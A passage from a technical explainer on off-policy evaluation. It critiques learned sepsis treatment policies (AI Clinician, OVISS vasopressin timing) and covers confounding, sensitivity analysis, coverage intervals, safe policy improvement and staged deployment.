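As a second kind of evidence, the AI Clinician paper reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were closest to the recommended ones and rose as the difference grew in either direction. Gottesman and colleagues found the same U-shaped pattern for their learned policy, for a policy that chose doses at random, and for one that never treated anybody. The pattern appears because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most of the dose levels a policy could recommend were close to zero compared with the largest doses, so a patient whose dose differed greatly from the recommendation had usually received a very large dose.

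They also found that learned recommendations depended heavily on how the program grouped patients into states. When they used 100 groups and changed only the random starting point of the grouping, the resulting policies matched the original on just 26% of treatment choices. Some of these differences may matter little, since several treatments can be about equally good for a patient. But rerunning the program would usually change the recommendation a doctor sees for a given patient.

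Learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients, which was clearly suspect. In the records, these patients nearly always received aggressive treatment and often died anyway. With almost no data on minimal treatment for such patients, the program could wrongly estimate that it led to better outcomes, a mistake that pessimism is meant to prevent.

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. A US trial published in 2023 randomly assigned 1,563 patients with low blood pressure from sepsis to restricted fluids with earlier vasopressors or to more fluids. By day 90, 14.0% of the restricted-fluid group and 14.9% of the other group had died before discharge home, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial didn't test the AI Clinician's individual recommendations, but it gives no reason to expect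 that this general change in treatment would halve mortality. Komorowski and colleagues described the AI Clinician as a proof of concept that needed testing on new patients.

### When to start vasopressin

A more recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), covers a narrower decision. Doctors usually give norepinephrine first to patients in septic shock, the form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, and may later add a second drug, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to learn a rule for when to add it. Each hour, the rule recommends either starting vasopressin or waiting.

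The rule was tested on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. It recommended vasopressin for 87% of them, whereas doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose was lower, at a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. The rule's estimated reward, calculated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than that of the doctors' decisions, with a 95% interval from 15 to 52.

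Coverage is again a concern. At least 5,698 of the 8,884 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin never received it. Among 2,362 who did receive it, only 338 started in the recommended hour. A plan with a grace period, such as starting within six hours of the recommendation, would match more patients, but its value might differ from the original rule's.

The reward is also hard to interpret as lives saved because it combines deaths with changes in blood pressure, norepinephrine dose and other measurements. In *ABC'S of AI*, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) note that a death subtracts 20 points while a reduction in norepinephrine adds 1, so many small improvements could outweigh a death.

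Kalimouttou and colleagues therefore also analysed deaths directly. In hours when doctors acted as the rule advised, the odds of death were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91) after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. But this result compares hours of agreement with hours of disagreement, and doesn't estimate how many patients would die if doctors always followed the rule. In many of the hours of agreement, doctors waited and the rule advised waiting.

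The result depended on choices in the analysis. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and no longer statistically significant. It also wasn't significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. However, checks found no statistically significant associations where none should exist, such as between following the rule and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour.

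Murray and colleagues also criticise the simple rules that OVISS used for comparison, such as waiting until norepinephrine reaches 0.7. Most doctors would consider that late, since current guidelines mention 0.25 to 0.5. Beating such a rule doesn't show that a complicated learned rule is better than a sensible fixed threshold.

### What hidden confounding does to each task

OVISS had no data on the source of a patient's infection or how quickly doctors brought it under control. Either could affect both the treatment and the chance of survival.

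Suppose half of all patients are severely ill in a way that doctors notice but the records omit. A drug raises survival from 50% to 60% in these patients and from 80% to 90% in the rest. Giving it to everyone would therefore raise overall survival from 65% to 75%. The table shows what an analyst would estimate by comparing treated with untreated patients.

| Severe patients treated | Other patients treated | Estimated survival with the drug | Estimated survival without it |
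|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 65% |
| 60% | 40% | 72% | 68% |
| 80% | 20% | 66% | 74% |

In the second row, both estimates are wrong by 3 percentage points, but a learner would still correctly choose the drug. In the third row, the bias is large enough to reverse the choice, which happens when doctors treat more than two thirds of the severe patients and less than one third of the others.

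More records of the same kind would not reduce these errors. Testing at other hospitals may not help either, because doctors there probably notice the same signs of severe illness. The analyst can estimate the value of current practice without these errors by averaging the recorded outcomes. Comparing a learned policy with current practice can therefore mean comparing a biased estimate with an unbiased one.

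Some study designs rely less on complete records. *Antiretroviral Therapy and Mortality in Rural South Africa* discusses comparing patients just above and just below an official CD4 threshold. These patients should be alike even in ways nobody recorded, but the comparison measures the treatment's effect only near that threshold.

### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

A sensitivity analysis asks how much hidden confounding it would take to change a conclusion. Kalimouttou and colleagues used the E-value, which is based on a bound for the largest possible bias. Suppose a hidden factor multiplies the risk of death by g and is g times as common in one group as in the other. It can then change the ratio of the two groups' risks by a factor of at most

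g²/(2g − 1).

Because death was common in the study, the square root of the odds ratio, √0.81 = 0.90, approximates the risk ratio. The bias must be a factor of 1/0.90 = 1.11 to bring this ratio up to 1, meaning no effect. The bound reaches 1.11 at g = 1.46, which is the E-value reported in the study.

| Strength of hidden factor, g | Largest bias | Possible true risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.03 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
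| 1.46 | 1.11 | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.68 to 1.20 |

With g = 1.2, the choice would be safe because the rule is beneficial throughout the range, although the size of the benefit is uncertain. With g = 2, following the rule could be harmful. These ranges don't account for random error. If the analyst starts from the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, a hidden factor of strength 1.27 is enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

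The bound describes the worst case, in which everyone in one group has the hidden factor. If 50% of one group and 34% of the other had a factor that multiplies the risk of death by 1.46, the bias would be only about 6%. An E-value of 1.46 therefore means that a factor equally strong in both respects must be at least that strong to explain the result alone, although a factor of that strength wouldn't necessarily explain it.

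Judging whether such a factor is likely takes medical knowledge. Murray and colleagues list antibiotics, bacterial cultures and control of the infection's source among the missing confounders, and warn that relatively small unrecorded differences could influence the result. They also note that earlier trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 1.04. Although those trials mostly tested whether to give the drugs, not when to start them, they suggest that a large benefit would be surprising.

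### Testing on new patients

Randomisation removes the need to record every confounder, and trials of vasopressin timing are under way. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison of two fixed thresholds at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. One plan starts vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the other starts it at 0.4. Each hospital switches between the plans every month, beginning with one chosen at random. Doctors may depart from the plan for individual patients, but the main analysis keeps every patient in their assigned group.

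The trial was designed for 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. If the lower threshold reduced deaths by only 5%, the reduction found in the pooled trials, mortality would fall by less than 2 percentage points, and the trial would probably not detect the difference. The trial may show whether earlier vasopressin is generally better, but it can't show whether the OVISS rule chooses the right time for each patient. Testing that would require a trial of the rule itself, preferably against a simple threshold.

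Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic plan a smaller pilot that would use software in the hospital's electronic records to randomise 300 patients to early or standard vasopressin. According to FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*, the main aim is to show that the software can produce two groups that start the drug at different norepinephrine doses. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the OVISS researchers plan to use their model in real clinical settings before expanding nationally.

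Other experiments study the doctors who would receive the advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested the AI Clinician's suggestions on 24 patient scenarios. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) gave critical care physicians AI advice on patient cases and compared their choices with experts' ratings of the possible treatments. A policy's effect in a hospital would depend partly on how doctors respond to it. Such experiments can show whether advice changes what doctors prescribe, but not whether patients would live longer.

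## What can be done when the data do not cover the policy to be deployed?

When records contain little evidence about a proposed policy, a full trial is the most expensive remedy. An analyst can learn something without new data, and much more by randomising a small share of decisions.

### Reporting an interval

A policy's value has a part that comes from actions in the data and a part that comes from actions missing from them. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, estimate the covered part as usual and put limits on the rest. If rewards lie between ℓ and u, and the policy takes a missing action with probability p, then

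covered part + p × ℓ ≤ J(π) ≤ covered part + p × u.

For the website's three-way policy, which chooses A, B and C equally often, this is the interval from 0.43 to 0.77. Its width is p × (u − ℓ), and more data of the same kind would not reduce it.

An analyst who knows the logging probabilities can estimate p, the probability that the policy to be deployed picks an action the logging policy never takes, without listing those actions. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that p and the expected average importance weight add up to 1, so the analyst can estimate p as 1 minus the average weight in the logged data.

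The interval is often much wider for sequences of decisions, because once the policy takes an action missing from the data, the analyst no longer knows which states follow. If the probability of taking such an action is 5% at each step, 64% of 20-step runs include at least one.

### Narrowing the interval with assumptions

Suppose a clinic has given a drug only to patients under 60, and a new plan would extend it to those aged 60 to 70, who make up 20% of all patients. The other 80%, whom the data cover, contribute 0.60 to the plan's value. The success rate in the older group must lie between 0 and 1, so that group adds between 0 and 0.20, and the plan's value is between 0.60 and 0.80.

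Now suppose the success rate is 0.70 just below age 60 and changes by at most 0.02 per year of age. At 65 it must then be between 0.60 and 0.80. If the older patients are spread evenly over the ten years, their average rate has the same limits, and the plan's value is between 0.72 and 0.76. The general rule is

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′,

where r(x) is the average reward of the action for people of kind x. For each uncovered kind of person, every covered kind gives an upper and a lower limit, and the analyst keeps the tightest ones.

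The data can show that a value of L is too small, but not that it is large enough. If the success rate fell by 0.03 per year between ages 50 and 55, the limit of 0.02 is wrong. Even if the rate changed slowly at every age below 60, it could still drop sharply at 62. Khan and colleagues therefore advise against committing to one value of L. They suggest deciding what the policy must achieve, finding the largest L for which the lower limit on the policy's performance meets that standard, and judging whether that L is plausible.

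One test of the method used an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page, where the site had chosen the featured article at random. Records were then removed to imitate a site that never showed certain articles to users who seemed unlikely to click, and the method evaluated policies that would show those articles to some of these users. Between 4.3% and 16.8% of visits were uncovered. With L = 1, a weak assumption on the scale used in the test, the intervals were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than those based on the reward range alone. A reward model that did not account for the missing coverage overestimated the policies' values.

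Another response to missing data is trimming, which drops the people for whom the policy would lead outside the data. Trimming therefore estimates the effect in the people who remain, rather than in the original population. In simulations by Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, 95% intervals from trimming covered the effect in the original population 37% of the time with 500 records and 5% of the time with 5,000. More data narrowed the intervals around the effect in the remaining people, so those intervals missed the original effect more often. Intervals based on a limit like L covered the original effect at least 95% of the time.

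Koo and colleagues also studied pesticide exposure and high blood pressure among 259 women in California's Salinas Valley. Farms there tend to use several pesticides together, so the data contain few women with low exposure to one kind and high exposure to the others. Reducing all seven kinds by up to 20% kept at least 97% of the women within the range of the data, and the interval method led to the same conclusion as a standard analysis that assumes coverage. Reducing only neonicotinoids by 20% put nearly half of the women outside that range, and the two methods led to different conclusions about whether the reduction would affect the risk of high blood pressure.

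### Value intervals for sequences

For sequences of decisions, Jiang and Huang's *Minimax Confidence Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization* (2020) builds an interval from the doubly robust estimator. The estimate, G(w, f), is a function f's prediction of the policy's value plus f's one-step prediction errors on the data, weighted by w. If f is the policy's true value function, G equals the policy's value, J(π), for any w. So if a set F contains the true value function, J(π) must lie between the smallest and largest values of G over F. The analyst can therefore look for weights that make this interval narrow.

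Suppose the analyst wants to evaluate "Always C" and assumes only that C's mean reward is within 0.10 of A's. If all the weights are zero, G is just f(C), which could be anything from 0 to 1. With a weight of 1/0.9 on A and zero on B,

G = f(C) + 0.70 − f(A),

which is between 0.60 and 0.80. The weights have turned an assumption about the difference between two actions into an interval for the value of one of them.

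G also equals J(π) for every f if w is the true occupancy ratio. Jiang and Huang's interval is therefore valid if either the set of functions contains the true value function or the set of weights contains the true ratio, and it shrinks to a point if both do. But if the policy reaches states or actions the data don't cover, no finite occupancy ratio exists. The interval's validity then depends on the set of functions containing the true value function, which the analyst can't verify.

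The theory behind the intervals also ignores sampling error. In tests on CartPole, the intervals often missed the true value when the dataset was small. Recomputing them on resampled data and widening them accordingly fixed this in the experiments.

### Keeping to policies that the data can check

If the analyst is free to choose the policy, the simplest solution is to rule out policies that can't be checked with the data. *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a common rule, which allows an action only if the behaviour policy takes it with a probability above some threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the weight for a single decision is always below 20. Liu and colleagues use eligible actions for a similar purpose. The weights still multiply over long sequences, so a policy can satisfy such a rule at every step and remain hard to check, as happened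 with the AI Clinician.

Restricting the policy to actions in the log may also exclude the best policy. Suppose the best action is missing from the log in 20% of situations, and its expected reward there is 0.30 higher than that of the best recorded action. The restriction then lowers the average reward by 0.06 per decision, and this loss can't be detected from the log.

Sachdeva and colleagues propose capping the total probability a policy gives to missing actions, which is looser than banning them all. With a cap of 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1, the interval for the policy's value is at most 0.05 wide, apart from sampling error. They compared the two rules on image-classification and credit-card data converted into logs of decisions. The ban performed poorly, probably because it often removed the best action. The cap did well on both datasets, and so did doubly robust learning. Giving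 the reward model fewer input features made doubly robust learning worse but didn't affect the cap, because the cap doesn't use that model.

### Showing that a policy is no worse than current practice

An organisation may not need to know a new policy's value if it can show that the policy is at least as good as the current one. For data from a behaviour policy μ, the difference in value is

J(π) − J(μ) = H × average over the data of [Q(s, π) − Q(s, a)],

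where Q is the true value function of π and a is the recorded action. The average is over states that the behaviour policy visited, so the formula contains no coverage ratio.

In the two-visit clinic, the learned plan starts with A and switches to B if the patient becomes severely ill. If the observed success rates are the true ones, starting with A and then following the plan is worth 0.845, and starting with B is worth 0.625. Half of the recorded patients started with B, so the plan's first choice adds 0.11 on average. At the second visit, 250 mildly ill patients received B. A would have raised their success rate by 0.20, which adds 0.05 when averaged over all 1,000 patients. Another 50 severely ill patients received A, and switching them to B subtracts 0.0025. The total is 0.1575, which equals the difference between the plan's value of 0.845 and the clinic's average of 0.6875. The plan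 would produce only 100 severe second visits per 1,000 patients, compared with 300 in the records, but the formula needs no correction for this difference.

The analyst still has to know Q, which may depend on actions missing from the data. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the candidate function that makes the new policy look worst relative to μ, with a penalty for functions that fit the data badly. If the candidates include the true Q, the result is a lower bound on the improvement over μ. When the new policy is μ, Q(s, μ) and Q(s, a) have the same average for every candidate, so the lower bound is zero. The learner picks the policy with the highest lower bound, which therefore can't be below zero, so the policy is no worse than μ.

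A lower bound on a policy's absolute value may be far too low for μ and less so for a worse policy, which the learner could then select. Whether this happens depends on how strongly the learner penalises poor fit. The relative bound, by contrast, is zero for μ at any strength of the penalty. The guarantee holds even with no penalty, when the method ignores the recorded rewards and simply imitates μ.

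With finite data, the learned policy may fall short of μ by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n, plus any error from an imperfect search. The candidate policies must also include μ. In one set of tests on Hopper, the method beat the behaviour policy at penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10. But on pen-human, a dataset of human demonstrations, the learned policy scored 53.1 and the behaviour policy 207.8. Cheng and colleagues suspect their candidate policies could not represent the demonstrators' behaviour.

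The policy an organisation wants to improve on may not be the one that produced the data. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with five cells in a row, where every run starts in the middle. The data contain only moves to the left, which lead to a reward of 0.1. The reference policy, which is the one to improve on, always moves right and would earn 1.0. The learner doesn't know about that reward, but some of the environments that fit the data have a large reward on the right. In those environments, a policy that didn't copy the reference's moves to the right would do worse than the reference, so the learner copies them. The resulting policy is at least as good as the reference, although the data can't be used to estimate the value of either.

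This guarantee holds only if the set of possible environments includes the true one and the learner can look up what the reference policy would do in any state. To also compete with the best covered policy, the method needs data that cover the reference policy.

In many public services, a fixed rule determines every decision, so the data contain no comparable people who received a different decision. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) changes such a rule only where the change would be an improvement even in the worst case allowed by a limit like L. In an artificial example, this raised the average benefit by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for the best possible rule.

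They also applied the method to a scoring system that advises judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, on releasing people before trial. A field experiment there had randomised whether the judge saw the scores, but not the scores themselves. The method flagged fewer people as high-risk if the assumed harm of a new violent crime was low enough, and kept the existing rule if it was high. It also left the release recommendations unchanged because the data were too noisy. A method designed to do no worse than the existing rule can therefore leave it unchanged, which doesn't show that the rule is good.

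Other methods limit changes to the existing policy. *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (2023) changes decisions only for people who are very likely to benefit. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) finds the standard worst-case approach too conservative and instead mixes the new and old policies state by state. Computing the best mixture is NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known.

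### Randomising a few decisions

A small amount of new data can replace many of these assumptions. According to Jiang and Xie, systems that make single decisions often include a little uniform randomisation so that their logs are useful for evaluation.

Suppose a site chooses between two actions and randomises 5% of its decisions with a fair coin. Each action then has at least a 2.5% chance of being chosen in every situation, so no importance weight exceeds 40. In 40,000 records, even an action that the site otherwise never takes appears about 1,000 times. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 1,000 records are enough to estimate the action's average reward to within 0.043 at 95% confidence.

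If the rarer action earns 0.20 less than the usual one, those 1,000 trials reduce total reward by 200 units, or 0.005 per visit. The site has to record the probability of each choice at the time, because the analyst may not be able to reconstruct it later.

The same log is less informative about small groups. If 1% of visitors belong to a certain group, only about 10 of them receive the rarer action. If this group matters, the site's operators could randomise more often within it.

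When a run involves many decisions, randomising each one separately may produce no complete runs of a new plan. If a system independently chooses the rarer action with probability 0.025 at each of 20 decisions, the chance that a run takes it every time is 0.025²⁰, which is effectively zero. Fitted Q evaluation can still combine steps from different runs if the recorded state captures everything relevant. If it doesn't, the experimenter can randomise whole runs instead. Assigning 2.5% of 40,000 runs to a new plan gives about 1,000 complete runs, and their average outcome estimates the plan's value without importance weights or a model. These runs are much less useful for evaluating other plans.

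### Collecting data to evaluate or to learn

An experimenter who can choose the logging probabilities should choose them differently for evaluation and learning. Suppose a site wants to evaluate a fixed policy π by estimating each action's average reward separately. With n observations, the variance of the estimated value is

Σ π(a)² σ(a)² / (n × μ(a)),

where σ(a) is the standard deviation of the action's reward. This is smallest when μ(a) is proportional to π(a) × σ(a). The evaluator therefore collects data mainly on actions that the policy takes often and whose results vary a lot, whether or not they are good.

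A learner needs to distinguish the best action from the actions with the closest mean rewards. The number of observations needed to rule out an action is roughly proportional to 1/gap², where the gap is the difference between its mean reward and the best action's. The table applies both rules to three actions with rewards of 0 or 1.

| Action | Mean reward | Share under target policy | Share of data for evaluation | Share of data for learning |
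|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.70 | 10% | 11% | about 50% |
| Y | 0.65 | 10% | 12% | about 50% |
| Z | 0.20 | 80% | 77% | 0.5% |

The learner soon stops trying Z, but the target policy chooses Z most of the time. Evaluating that policy to a given precision therefore takes about 120 times as many observations with the learner's allocation as with the evaluator's. Comparing X and Y takes about 4.4 times as many observations with the evaluator's allocation as with the learner's.

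Nobody knows the means and standard deviations in advance, so an experimenter has to start with a rough allocation and adjust it. Jiang and Xie note that if the policy to be evaluated is also unknown, choosing actions uniformly gives the smallest worst-case weight, which equals the number of actions.

Value intervals can also guide the search for a better policy. Jiang and Huang suggest using the policy with the highest lower limit for deployment and the one with the highest upper limit for collecting data. If the latter performs well below its upper limit, and the assumptions behind that limit hold, it must have led to situations or actions that the old data covered poorly. On the website, C has the highest upper limit, so an experimenter looking for the best action would try it. But trying C would waste visits if the only question were how much B earns.

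Old data can also mislead a learner that keeps collecting data, for example if customers have changed since the old data were recorded. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) presents a method that maintains one estimate from new data alone and another from old and new data together, and relies on whichever has the tighter guarantee. Its regret bound is never worse than the one for learning from new data alone, and is better if the old data have good coverage and come from a similar enough environment. The method requires a known limit on how much the old and new environments can differ.

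### Releasing a policy in stages

A value interval can help decide how widely to use an unproven policy at first. If a share q of decisions follows the new policy and the rest follow current practice, the expected loss per decision is at most

q × (value of current practice − lower limit for the new policy).

The website currently earns 0.69 per visit, and the three-way policy could earn as little as 0.43. If the site's operators will accept an expected loss of 0.005 per visit, they can use the three-way policy for about 2% of visits.

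This first stage also serves as an evaluation, because the target policy now generates its own data. Its coverage ratio is therefore 1, and the site can average the rewards without reweighting them. The site should choose the visits at random, because volunteers or unusually easy cases would give a misleading average. Suppose the first 1,000 visits earn 0.72 on average, with a lower confidence limit of 0.665. The largest plausible loss has then fallen from 0.26 to 0.025 per visit, so the site can expand the policy to about 20% of visits within the same tolerance.

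The site also needs rules for stopping and expanding, preferably written down before the release. If the two policies are equally good, checking an ordinary 5% test ten times at even intervals and stopping at the first significant result gives a false alarm about 19% of the time. A simple correction is to divide the 5% among the planned checks. With ten checks, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of 0.055 after 1,000 visits, the margin used for the limit of 0.665, and 0.017 after 10,000. The site could stop if the upper limit falls below an acceptable minimum and expand if the lower limit rises above it.

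A learning method with an adjustable degree of caution can make the stages more gradual. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting at the setting that imitates the behaviour policy, then changing the setting step by step in live use. In theory, each version should be about as good as current practice or better, which makes the live tests less risky. This result depends on the same assumptions that apparently failed for the human demonstrations, which is a reason to keep the stopping rule.

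Small stages often miss rare harms. If none of the first 1,000 patients treated under a plan has a particular serious reaction, the 95% upper confidence limit on its frequency is still about 0.3%, or 300 cases among 100,000 patients. A one-month stage will also miss harms that take a year to appear.

Some policies perform differently at full scale. A trading strategy that profits from small orders may lose money on large ones, and a plan that sends 2% of patients to a specialist clinic may fail when it sends all of them. Such policies need a new evaluation at each expansion, because results from the smaller stage don't cover the conditions the larger stage creates.
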